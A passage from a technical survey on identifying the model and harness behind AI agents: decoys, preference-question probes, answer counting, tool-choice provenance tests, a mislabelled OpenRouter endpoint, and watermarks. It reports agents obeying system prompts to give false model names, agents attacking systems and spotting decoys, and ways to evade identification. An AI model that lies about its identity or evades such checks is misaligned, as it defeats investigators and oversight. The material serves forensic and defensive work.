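Agents often name their model correctly to a decoy, even though models are unreliable when someone simply asks them what they are. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each, and only 8 percent of the answers gave the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" all ten times, yet it named itself correctly in 91 percent of its runs against the Shibboleth decoys. The harness had probably supplied the name. Several agents declared names beginning with "openrouter/", which is how a harness's settings would list a model it gets through OpenRouter. If so, the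 method depends on harnesses that expose those settings to the model, and an operator could defeat it by hiding them.

### Matching the writing

If an agent gives no valid name, Shibboleth analyzes the agent's writing instead. A program breaks each text into overlapping strings of two to five characters, so that "rollback" yields "ro", "rol", "roll" and so on. It counts the strings, giving more weight to those that few texts contain, and averages the results across the session's texts. The resulting long list of numbers, *f*, describes the agent's writing.

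The researchers had already done the same with recorded attacks by each known model, which gave every model *m* a template *T*ₘ. They compare the new session with each template and choose the model with the highest value of

cos(*f* − μ, *T*ₘ − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the recorded sessions. Subtracting it removes what the texts have in common, which is a lot because every agent writes about the same substations. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists of numbers differ from the average in the same direction, regardless of the amount of text. To add a new model, the researchers need only record a few of its attacks and average them. They also tried more complicated classifiers, which did no better and worked less well with new models.

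### Results for 15 models

The main test used 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Luna, Grok 4.6 and several from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, and the others ran in Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode, three popular general-purpose harnesses. Each run had one of seven tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, stealing credentials, copying sensitive data or getting in unnoticed. Each task came in five wordings. To test text matching under realistic conditions, the researchers repeatedly left one task or harness out of the templates and then tried to identify the runs that used it.

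Besides the MCP server, they tested a fake server that accepts remote logins over SSH and a fake office for approving changes, which uses the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for messages between agents.

| Decoy | Declared name alone | Writing alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| A2A change office | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | No prose collected | 84% |

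The ranges cover tests with familiar conditions, a new task and a new harness. Guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time.

The declared names account for nearly all of the combined accuracy, and the writing adds only two or three percentage points. The writing helps most with models that seldom give a valid name, such as Tencent's Hy3, where it raised accuracy from 69 to 79 percent. The 90 to 92 percent therefore measures how well the decoys work against operators who don't try to hide their model.

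An agent's writing alone can still narrow the search for its model. The true model was among the top three candidates in 54 to 67 percent of runs on the MCP server and 75 to 78 percent on the A2A decoy.

The test included few of the most capable proprietary models, because they refuse to carry out attacks. Claude Opus 5 was included only through a special access programme. There are no templates for models outside the test, but a declared name can still identify them. During a small trial on the open internet, a decoy identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the test. The researchers could not independently check this identification, because the attacker was real.

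### Identifying the harness from its habits

The harness affects what an agent writes much less than the model does, so Pasquini and colleagues built a separate decoy to identify the harness. The decoy poses as a system that installs software on a group of machines. It creates situations that each harness handles differently, without ever asking the agent about itself.

The first involves *secret masking*. Some harnesses hide anything that looks like a password before the model reads it, and they don't all recognise the same kinds of credential. The decoy's log contains three fake credentials, and the agent can use any of them to continue.

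| Harness | Password in a web address | Two-part token | Three-part token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Shown in full | Masked | Masked |
| OpenClaw | Masked | Shown in full | Masked |
| OpenCode | Shown in full | Shown in full | Shown in full |
| Claude Code | Shown in full | Shown in full | Shown in full |

Hermes Agent shortens tokens to their first six and last four characters, so an agent that logs in with the complete two-part token is probably not running in it. If an agent tries a shortened token, the way it was shortened can identify the harness.

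*Time limits* help separate the remaining candidates. The decoy takes 150 seconds to answer a request that should get an almost immediate reply. Some harnesses cancel the command after a fixed time, which closes the connection to the decoy. Others leave the command running but let the model continue, so new requests arrive while the old one is still open. The decoy also offers a log that sends a line every 45 seconds, which shows whether a harness cancels commands that have stopped producing output or commands that have run too long overall.

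A decoy can also show how a harness handles *parallel calls*. Its instructions tell the agent to check several machines, and each check takes a second or two. If the model requests four checks at once, some harnesses run them together, so their requests overlap at the decoy, while others wait for each answer before sending the next request.

Before the test, the researchers read the source code of about 20 harnesses to predict how each would behave. Each observation matches a set of possible harnesses, and the method picks the harness that appears in every set. It was right in 92 percent of runs overall. Its accuracy was 87 percent for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93 percent for OpenCode and 96 percent for Claude Code.

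About half of the correct answers came from observations that only the harness could have caused, and such observations never led to a wrong answer. The other half were less certain because the model could have produced the same pattern, for instance by setting its own time limit or requesting one check at a time. Most of the remaining failures were sessions that had only four to six requests or in which the model's own choices led the rules to a wrong answer. The result for Claude Code is hard to interpret because only Claude Opus 5 ran in it, so some of the patterns may have come from the model. An operator can change a harness's settings, and its makers can change the defaults in any update, so the rules need regular checking.

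Knowing the harness also helps identify the model. An investigator who knows that the intruder used OpenClaw can recreate the case in OpenClaw instead of in every common harness.

### When the operator tells the agent to lie

An operator who knows about these decoys can tell the agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the A2A decoy with six models and a single task (gaining initial access). They used the system prompt to instruct the agent never to reveal its model and always to answer with a particular false name, such as Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The decoy accepted the false names because they belonged to real models outside the 15.

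The agents gave the false name in 92 percent of runs. The accuracy of declared names fell from 95 to 8 percent, and so did the combined accuracy, because the combined method accepts any valid name as correct. Accuracy from writing alone fell only from 81 to 77 percent, and with only six models, a difference that small could be chance.

These two figures are much higher than the 36 to 54 percent in the main test, and they aren't a reliable guide to the accuracy to expect against a lying intruder. The lying test used only the A2A decoy, where matching by writing works better than on the MCP server. Its templates also came from the complete A2A data, so they included every harness and task. These advantages can't explain the whole difference, because writing alone reached only 54 percent on the A2A decoy in the main test, even under familiar conditions. The choice of models doesn't explain much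 either, since these six were only slightly easier than average to identify by their writing. Most of the difference probably comes from using a single task. Agents seeking access have a good reason to complete the paperwork, whereas the main test also included tasks that may have led to less writing, and it counted runs with no text as failures. The lying test does show that telling an agent to hide its name doesn't change its writing much.

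The researchers suggest accepting a declared name only if it belongs to a model with a template, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised accuracy against lying agents from 8 to 79 percent. It worked only because none of the false names belonged to a model with a template, so an operator could get around it by choosing one that does. Checking the declared name against the writing wouldn't solve the problem, because when writing alone is right about half the time, the two will also disagree in about half of all honest runs.

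An operator could also disguise the writing, for example by having a second model rewrite every text. The test did not cover this.

### Preference questions disguised as a CAPTCHA

Yan and colleagues' method, CAPTA, identifies the model behind an agent by its answers to multiple-choice questions that have no right answer, rather than by names or prose. It imitates a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, so the agent has to answer the questions before it can get what it came for. When asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue.

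Whether models give different answers depends on both the wording of the question and the options offered. Four models all picked the lion when asked for the most iconic symbol of Africa, but when asked to choose an African animal, their usual choices were the giraffe, the elephant, the zebra and the lion. If most models agree on an answer, removing it from the options often makes them diverge. A question with 30 possible options has about a billion combinations of them, so CAPTA uses a language model to search for good ones.

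For each model and question, the researchers recorded 50 answers and estimated how likely the model is to choose each option:

probability = (times chosen + 1) / (50 + number of options)

Adding 1 to each count prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling out the right model. Suppose two models are each asked a ten-option question 50 times, and model A always chooses red while model B never does. The estimated probabilities of "red" are 51/60 for A and 1/60 for B, so that answer is 51 times as likely from A as from B. If two independent questions each separate the models this well, the two answers together are 51 × 51 = 2,601 times as likely from A. CAPTA multiplies the probabilities for all the answers and names the model with the highest product.

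With ten questions, it identified 25 models with an average accuracy of 99.0 percent. Grok 4.5 was the hardest to identify, at 93.4 percent, and was mostly confused with Grok 4.6. In a more realistic test, seven models each ran in four harnesses and tried to look up the weather. Average accuracy across the 28 combinations was 94.1 percent after ten answers and 99.7 percent after 30, which took three visits. No agent refused to answer. Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1 percent after ten answers, possibly because OpenClaw warns the model not to trust outside content.

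CAPTA also works fairly well when the true model is missing from the list. With 20 models on the list and five left off, it used 30 questions and recognised 89.9 percent of the missing models as unknown, while still identifying 94.7 percent of the others.

These results are much better than Shibboleth's for writing alone, but the conditions were easier. The agents were running harmless errands, not attacks, and nobody had told them to hide anything. Accuracy also depended on the format of the reference answers. When agents answered ten questions at once, accuracy after two rounds was 99.7 percent if the reference answers were collected the same way, but 73 percent if they came from questions asked separately.

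An operator who recognised the questions could tell the agent to answer at random. Yan and colleagues propose mixing in real CAPTCHA puzzles that the agent has to solve correctly, which would stop it from answering everything at random. But an agent that could tell the puzzles from the other questions could solve the puzzles and answer the rest at random. CAPTA would then probably report an unknown model, which is better than naming the wrong one.

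Yan and colleagues present CAPTA as a threat. A dishonest shop could use it to identify the model behind a customer's agent, then show the agent content designed to exploit that model's weaknesses. A defender could use the same questions to identify the model behind an attacker's agent.

### Decoys that agents recognise or ignore

A decoy collects nothing useful from an agent that recognises it and leaves. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), agents correctly recognised 19 percent of common open-source decoys without help, and 97 percent when their prompt explained the known signs. Researchers had already published flaws in those decoys. A newly designed decoy has no published flaws, but it loses this advantage once attackers learn how it works. Shibboleth's code is public, so its existing decoys will probably become less effective, but its makers intend to keep generating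 new ones automatically.

Realistic behaviour also helps a decoy go unrecognised. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that knew they might be facing a decoy. They recognised most decoys that followed simple fixed rules, but only 24 percent of those in which a language model wrote the replies. Agents that recognised the latter often cited contradictory answers or slow responses. Adding planted instructions raised the recognition rate to 50 percent. By contrast, no agent in Pasquini and colleagues' comparison treated the required model name as hostile during the attack, although two of nine cited it as a reason for suspicion in interviews afterwards.

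Agents can also miss a decoy because they don't need it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) placed fake files and services beside a real leaked key. In both sessions, the agent took the real key and never touched the decoys. When Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a fake one, agents used it in 19 of 20 sessions. The experiments were small and used only small models, but it makes sense to put a decoy where the attacker has to look. After an intrusion, the obvious place is the security hole the company has just closed, in case the agent returns.

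Ghifiardi also ran a legitimate agent that already had a valid key in its instructions. It found the fake key, used it instead and was blocked. A visit to a decoy may therefore come from an innocent customer's agent, so anyone who identifies the model behind the visit needs to check what else the agent did before treating it as the intruder.

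## Querying a suspect service to learn which model it runs

Investigators can sometimes contact an agent directly instead of waiting for it to reach a decoy. They can talk to it, give it work or buy access to the service behind it. The target might be a chatbot that offers pensioners a fake investment, a reseller that sells a well-known model at half price, or a coding agent whose maker doesn't say which model it uses.

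These cases raise two separate questions. In *identification*, the investigator tries to find out which of many models is running, and needs examples from every candidate. In *verification*, a seller has named a model, and the investigator checks whether the service really runs it. This requires examples from only that model, but they must come from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service or a downloaded copy of open weights. The scam chatbot calls for identification because nobody has said which model it runs, while the reseller calls for verification. A failed verification shows only that the service differs from the reference, so the investigator still needs identification to find out what is running instead.

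Asking the service for its model's name settles neither question, since many models give a false one.

### LLMmap's eight questions

Most later methods start from, or compare themselves with, the one that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, developed for applications built on language models. They wanted questions that draw different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts. They wrote or generated about 50 candidates, which included:

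- harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, because models word their refusals differently
- ethical or factual questions with an expected answer, such as whether climate change is real
- questions about the model itself, such as when its training data ends, because even invented answers differ between models
- sentences that mix languages, to see which language the model replies in

A search program then chose the eight questions that worked best together. A small neural network used the eight answers to identify the model as one of 42 versions. Its training examples came from simulated applications with varied system prompts, randomness settings and extra components such as document search, so that it would learn to identify the model despite these differences. It identified the correct version more than 95 percent of the time.

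Later tests gave lower figures. Bhardwaj and Mishra wrote their own system prompts and measured about 75 percent accuracy with eight questions, or 86 percent after adding a second classifier that used the model's answers to ordinary prompts. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested LLMmap on 24 recent models inside three coding harnesses and measured between 45 and 57 percent. The candidate models differed from test to test, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but 95 percent accuracy is too much to expect when a service is set up differently from the training examples.

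The questions are also easy to spot. A scammer who reads the transcripts would notice a request for bomb-making instructions, and a dishonest seller could recognise the published questions and pass them to the genuine model.

### Counting one-word answers

Trivial questions attract less attention, and a given model's answers to them are surprisingly consistent. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o answered 42, 37 or 57.

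To see how many answers an investigator needs, suppose that model A, when asked for a number from 1 to 10, answers "7" in 80 percent of trials and model B does so in 40 percent. Each "7" from the suspect service is then 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as likely if the service runs A as if it runs B. An answer other than "7" is 0.2/0.6, or one third, as likely. As in CAPTA, the investigator multiplies the factors for all the answers. The product is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the whole set of answers is if the service runs A as if it runs B.

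It is easier to add the natural logarithms of the factors, which are measured in *nats*. If A is running, each query adds on average

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33 nats

Reaching a likelihood ratio of 1,000, or ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats, takes about 21 queries on average, but the result varies by chance. Seventeen "7"s out of 21 give a ratio of 2¹⁷/3⁴ ≈ 1,600, while 16 give only about 270. If A is running, 21 queries reach 1,000 in 59 percent of cases, and about 45 queries reach it in 95 percent.

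The calculation assumes each answer is independent. If the host stores its first answer and repeats it, 45 queries give no more information than one. The calculation also assumes the model is either A or B. A third model that answers "7" in 80 percent of trials would give the same result as A.

Asking many different questions helps rule out such lookalikes. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) gave 94 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 96 requests such as "Name a color" and "Name a poet", each with an instruction to reply in one word, and counted each model's answers. It identified a model from new answers by scoring the candidates in much the same way as CAPTA does.

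One answer to each of ten questions identified the exact model 54.5 percent of the time, and using forty questions raised this to 92.5 percent. Guessing would be right about 1 percent of the time. Unusual answers helped a lot, and when Parikh counted only how often the answers matched each model's favourite answers, accuracy with forty questions fell to 76 percent.

He also tested ten of the models on a second host under code names, and recorded his guesses before looking at the key. All ten guesses were right when he used nearly all the questions, and eight were right with the best twenty. However, the method chooses only from a fixed set of models, and he did not test a way to report that a model is outside that set.

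Bruckner used counts of this kind mainly for verification. He asked 165 models ten questions in each of four languages, then compared half of a model's answers with the other half or with half of another model's answers. At the cut-off where the false rejection and false acceptance rates were equal, both were 7.3 percent. With only eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, which takes about 120 queries, both were 10.6 percent.

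A real audit is harder because the reference usually comes from a different host. In Bruckner's data, the AUROC (the chance that a genuine match looks closer than an impostor) was 0.971 when both halves came from the same mix of hosts and 0.880 when the hosts differed. Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, including some flagship models. Parikh could include them because he kept each model's default reasoning setting.

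### Holding a conversation with a scam chatbot

Forty one-word questions would look odd in a chat about an investment. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) studies what an investigator can learn from ordinary conversation. A "detective" agent held 240,000 labelled conversations, on topics such as customer support and negotiation, with agents spanning six base models and 40 system prompts.

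A simple classifier using word choice, short strings of characters and features such as punctuation identified the base model in 98 percent of conversations. It distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from the larger GPT-OSS-120B 95 percent of the time. However, the test included only six candidate models, most of them small. The researchers could not check this kind of identification on real services because the operators don't disclose which models they use.

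They also tried to recognise the system prompt, which could help police connect scams. Collecting about 1,000 labelled conversations for every possible prompt would be impractical, so they trained a program to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent. In the main test, the agents in every "different" pair used the same base model with different prompts, and none of the prompts had appeared in training. The AUROC was 0.768 when the program compared one conversation from each agent and 0.943 when it compared 50 from each.

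At one cut-off for a single pair of conversations, the program recognised 37 percent of the true matches and wrongly matched 9.5 percent of the others. With 50 conversations per agent, it recognised 76 percent and wrongly matched 7.3 percent. A company that suspects an unannounced change in its chatbot can easily collect 50 conversations from before and after the suspected date, but a detective talking to a scammer may get only three.

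The researchers also tested their program on real conversations. They took chats with five airlines' assistants, removed the airlines' names and disguised the flight details. The program compared these chats with an AUROC of 0.867 using one conversation per assistant and 0.927 using 50. On conversations with suspected scammers the AUROC was 0.96, but this was inflated by whole messages that the scammers reused, and it fell to 0.81 without them. A match between two scam accounts suggests that they use the same model and prompt, but they may still have different operators, for instance if two gangs bought the same ready-made chatbot.

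### Giving a coding agent a job

An investigator who can run a coding agent has more evidence than the agent's prose. Wang, Xie and colleagues designed three small programming tasks, each in two versions, to bring out habits that a finished program wouldn't reveal.

| Job | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The prompt doesn't mention testing | The prompt requires a test and a report of the result |
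| Run the tests, then fix a function that recognises even numbers | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Tidy usernames according to a written specification | The tests agree with the specification | One test contradicts it |

In one round of the first job, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 also reread the file after changing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up where the function was used and ran the tests. The method turns all six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tested after its last edit and whether it looked into an error before retrying. It then compares these measurements with those from 15 earlier sets of runs by each known model.

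With 24 candidates, top-1 accuracy was 91 percent in the harness OpenCode, 96 percent in mini-swe-agent and 99 percent in OpenHands. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested models that were left off the candidate list but belonged to families still on it. The method correctly named 71 to 76 percent of samples from listed models and wrongly accepted 12 to 15 percent of samples from unlisted models as listed. LLMmap wrongly accepted at least 90 percent of those samples.

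To get these results, the investigator must know the harness and collect reference runs in it. Nobody has yet tested the method on an unknown harness, or on an agent that switches models partway through. The method is therefore better suited to a developer who runs an open-source harness and doubts the model service behind it than to someone examining a finished commercial product.

Failed tool calls provide another clue. Each model family splits text into chunks, called *tokens*, in its own way. In AgentTrace, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to copy an awkward value, such as an ID containing an invisible character, exactly into a tool call. GPT-4o usually succeeded, but Llama 3 models often produced a malformed call that the tool rejected. After a rejection, the 8-billion-weight version tended to cut the value short and fail again, while the 70-billion-weight version more often encoded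 the character properly and succeeded.

The first failure alone couldn't distinguish the two Llama models, because they divide text identically. Adding the order of the repairs raised accuracy for that pair from 50 to 93 percent. Across six models, the method was correct in 96.0 percent of trials with 50 such values and 92.8 percent with ten, even though the system prompt told every substitute to claim to be GPT-4o.

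All six models are older and ran in the same harness. The investigator also has to see the rejected calls and the error messages. If the harness cleans up each value before passing it on, many of the errors disappear.

### Testing a seller's claim without accusing honest sellers

To verify which model a suspect service runs, an investigator can compare the service with a trusted copy of the model and test whether they differ by more than chance would produce. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using the model's choice of tools. It offers the model several tools that would do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and records which one the model picks. It shuffles the order of the tools each time and keeps their descriptions equally long, so that neither order nor length affects the choice.

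1. The investigator prepares 20 such situations and presents each one 50 times to the suspect service and 50 times to the reference, which makes 1,000 queries to each.

2. A program works out how often each service picked each tool, squares the differences and adds them up.

3. The program mixes the two services' answers for each situation, deals them out again at random into two equal groups and recalculates the total. It repeats this 1,000 times to find out how large a difference chance alone can produce.

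4. If the real difference is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the seller's claim.

The method distinguished the two models in all 630 pairings of 36 open-weight models, and never found a difference when comparing a model with itself. It also distinguished nine OpenAI models from one another.

AgentProv's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms when a host adds a system prompt. The researchers tested five small models with unchanged weights, giving each one three different system messages: a blank one, "You are a helpful assistant" and a longer customer-service prompt. AgentProv wrongly rejected one of the 15 combinations, or 7 percent. Two earlier tests that compare text, Model Equality Testing and a rank-based uniformity test, wrongly rejected 67 and 53 percent. Even with the blank message, Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models.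 The gap is wide, but 15 cases are too few to establish AgentProv's false-alarm rate precisely.

Sellers can also cheat on only some requests. If model A in the earlier example handles 70 percent of requests and model B the rest, "7" appears in 68 percent of answers, which looks much more like A than B. AgentProv stopped detecting GPT-4o-mini sold as GPT-4o once the genuine model handled half the requests, and GPT-5.4-mini sold as GPT-5.4 once the genuine model handled 40 percent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, which estimates the share of requests that go to a substitute model and tries to identify that model. IRIS sets the number of queries based on the measured information per query, much like the calculation that gave 21 above.

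A seller who recognises the test questions can evade the test more effectively by sending only those questions to the genuine model. Keeping some questions private makes this harder. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's choices in 48 situations. The small model passed the test in those situations but failed in 12 new ones.

A rejection is more trustworthy when cheating is more common. Suppose a test misses 7 percent of services that run a substitute model and wrongly flags 7 percent of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 services run a substitute, the test catches about nine of them and flags about 69 honest services. If 460 do, close to the share of shadow APIs that failed identification in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, it catches about 428 and flags about 38 honest ones.

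An investigator should also test the whole procedure on services whose models are known. Zhang and colleagues set up six for this purpose. Three ran the advertised model, and three ran a substitute, such as GLM-4-9B under the name GPT-5.

### A Gemma model sold as Llama 4 Maverick

Parikh used his one-word questions to check hosts on OpenRouter in October 2026. He asked each of 96 *endpoints* (one host's copy of one model) all 96 questions four times. Together, the endpoints offered 13 open-weight models. The answers matched the advertised model at 92 endpoints. The four mismatches were quite different from one another.

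The clearest case was an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers most closely matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st among the 94 candidates. Parikh then sent three more messages and compared the billed input token counts. The token count for the same message usually differs between models that divide text differently.

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B elsewhere | Llama 4 Maverick elsewhere |
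|---|---|---|---|
| What is today's date? | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| A request to quote any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| What is your name, and which company made you? | 24 | 24 | 21 |

Two of the endpoint's three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4. That would be weak evidence alone, but replies from the other two Maverick endpoints that Parikh queried always named Llama and Meta. The bill is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's wording. Together, the three kinds of evidence make an innocent explanation unlikely.

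The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not explain the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint. Customers who had let OpenRouter choose a host may well have received Gemma's answers without knowing. On the day of the audit, four of Parikh's ten requests for Maverick that specified no host had the suspect endpoint's token counts.

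The endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 was probably running that model with reasoning switched off, although its answers looked like those of an older model, Kimi K2. When Parikh switched off reasoning at other hosts of K2.5, their answers also looked like K2's. This similarity doesn't rule out that the endpoint was serving K2.

An endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash was closest to a Qwen model in the first run and to Grok 4.5 in two later ones. This inconsistency suggests that something about the endpoint is different but doesn't identify the model. The last mismatch was on Mistral's own service, where the answers to requests for Mistral Small 3.2 mostly resembled those of a newer Mistral release. The two releases count tokens identically, so the billed token counts couldn't distinguish them. Parikh left both cases unresolved.

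His follow-up is a good routine for any mismatch. The investigator should repeat the questions on another day, try them with a system prompt and with reasoning switched off, and put them to other hosts of the same model. These checks are cheap, since the original audit cost $7.20.

### What else changes the answers

**System prompts.** Parikh gave 14 models a short system prompt and compared their answers with references collected without one. "You are a helpful assistant" lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and "You are Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered it by 9 to 16. Collecting more answers recovered some of the lost accuracy, and asking 31 questions four times each still identified 91 to 94 percent of the models.

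Investigators often can't tell from the conversation whether a host has added a prompt, but the billed token count may show it. A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o but 1,247 on Grok 4.7. A normal count does not prove that nothing was added, because several OpenAI models correctly stated the current date even though the tokens supplying it were not billed.

LLMmap's poor results inside coding harnesses show that references collected in a plain chat may not match an agent. As with passive identification, the investigator should collect references in the same harness and with the same tools as the suspect agent where possible.

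Bruckner treated the same question in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic as four separate measurements. An investigator questioning a scam chatbot in Russian should collect the reference answers in Russian too, since the number or animal a model names most often may differ between languages.

**Filters and rewriting.** A filter that replaces every refusal with the same sentence removes the differences in wording that some LLMmap questions rely on. Rewriting ordinary replies interferes less with identification. When White and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase everything an agent wrote, the AUROC for matching conversations fell by 0.10, and using ten conversations per agent raised it to 0.94. Methods based on actions can avoid the problem. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a fixed change to agents' final replies, their action-based method lost no accuracy on a panel of six models, while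 Model Equality Testing lost 67 percentage points in one harness and 33 in another.

**Silent updates.** Parikh retested fourteen models after a few weeks to three months, and they gave the same favourite answer to 89 percent of the questions, so reference answers can stay useful for some time. But a host can replace a model overnight. If an agent caused harm in June and the investigator questions the service in September, the answers identify the model running in September. To link that model to the harm, the investigator needs transcripts from June or the host's records of which version was running then.

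## Looking for watermarks in what the agent wrote

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's output so that it can recognise the output later. Any watermark in text the agent has already written stays there even if the host later replaces the model. However, only some providers add watermarks, and usually only the provider can check for them.

### How a secret key marks a sentence

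*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the watermark design that is easiest to follow. Before a model writes each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next. Suppose an agent is writing to a company it has broken into and has so far written "We have copied your".

1. **Dividing the vocabulary.** The host's software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce it again. Here "files" happens to be green and "data" red.

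2. **Favouring one part.** The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. "Files" and "data" fit about equally well, so the bonus makes "files" more likely. It is too small to make the model write "giraffe", even if that is green too.

3. **Choosing and repeating.** The software picks a token at random according to the adjusted scores, then makes new lists for the next one.

4. **Counting.** Later, somebody who has the key recreates the lists for each position in the text and counts the green tokens.

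The detector turns this count into a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is how many of them are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, so the top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation in the green count.

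If γ is 0.25 and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to half, a 200-token text has 100 green tokens where chance would give 50, and *z* is about 8.2. A 16-token text has eight where chance would give four, and *z* is only about 2.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues classify a text as watermarked when *z* is above 4, which should happen for about three in 100,000 unmarked texts. At this watermark strength, a text needs about 48 tokens to reach 4.

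The formula is an approximation and is least accurate for short texts. Under this approximation, about 1 percent of unmarked texts would have a *z* of 2.3 or higher, but an exact calculation for 16 tokens gives 2.7 percent. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that this score produces more false alarms in practice than theory predicts.

The best-known watermark in commercial use is Google's SynthID-Text, which replaces the lists with a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities and gives each one values based on the key and the preceding tokens. The candidate with the higher value wins each round. The detector averages the values of the tokens in the text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version on two open-weight models in *Watermarks Without Verification*, using a setting that leaves the probabilities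 of any single response unchanged. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39 percent of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400. The *z* of 8.2 above therefore assumes a much stronger mark than this one.

At 200 tokens, a positive result is 39 times as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one. A negative result does little to rule the model out, because 61 percent of marked texts also test negative, compared with 99 percent of unmarked ones. False positives add up when there are many texts to check. If none of the roughly 18,000 posts that the researchers found after the Hugging Face intrusion were marked, the test would still flag about 180 of them at this threshold.

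### Why commands and clicks seldom carry a readable mark

Many shell commands are shorter than 16 tokens, and the agent has little freedom in how to write them. It has to spell a file name exactly, whichever of the watermark's lists the tokens are on. Nemecek and colleagues found that watermark detection on code was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57. Between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

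Tool calls with a fixed format have the same problem. Clicks are worse, because the target receives a position on the page and none of the model's tokens. *AgentMark* (2026) gives an example in which a log may reduce a sentence about a user bookmarking a travel post to "bookmarking" and "tagging".

Emails, reports, wiki posts and long entries in forms are more promising, because the model chooses their words as usual, even inside a tool call. An investigator can also combine short messages by the same agent. Thirteen messages of 16 tokens each, in which half the tokens are green, together give a *z* of about 8.3. The investigator should count repeated sentences only once. The first few tokens of each message may be unusable, because their green lists depended on earlier text that the target never received.

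A decoy can be designed to collect enough text. Shibboleth's decoys already require an agent to write some text, and a similar decoy could require several hundred words.

### Watermarks in the choice of actions

Researchers have also tried watermarking an agent's actions. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scheme, Agent Guide, that works much like the green list. At each step, a key favours some of the available actions, and the detector tests whether the agent chose them more often than expected by chance.

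*AgentMark* encodes an identifier in the agent's choices of what to do next. It asks the model to estimate how likely it is to take each possible step, then uses these probabilities and a key to pick one. If an agent is equally likely to search a catalogue or open a category page, searching could stand for 0 and opening the page for 1, so the choice carries one bit. If the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, the choice can carry at most 0.47 bits on average. A 32-bit identifier therefore needs at least 32 even choices, or about 68 with a 90/10 split. The method keeps the overall probability of each step the same, so the agent should work as well as before, and *AgentMark* reports that performance held up in embodied, tool-use and social tests.

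Reading the identifier back is harder. *AgentMark* claims that the identifier survives rewording of the observations, the text that tells the agent about its surroundings. But *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that bit recovery in *AgentMark*'s own test fell to 16.8 percent when the observations were paraphrased. That test kept the key fixed at each step, so a system whose key depends on the exact wording could do worse. Renaming a tool also broke decoding for all three earlier schemes that Ji, Wan and colleagues considered.

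Ji and colleagues instead mark groups of actions with similar meanings. This makes the watermark more robust to paraphrase but roughly halves the information each step can carry, so the 32-bit identifier would need about 64 even choices. Keeping the grouping secret also makes forgery much harder. An adaptive forger succeeded every time when the scheme had no secret grouping, but no more often than the false-positive rate when it did.

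These schemes suit a company that wants to recognise its own agents. They can identify an owner only if that owner installed the watermark beforehand, and an intruder's operator has no reason to do so. A victim's log also lacks most of the observations and options that the agent had at each step.

### Which providers mark their text

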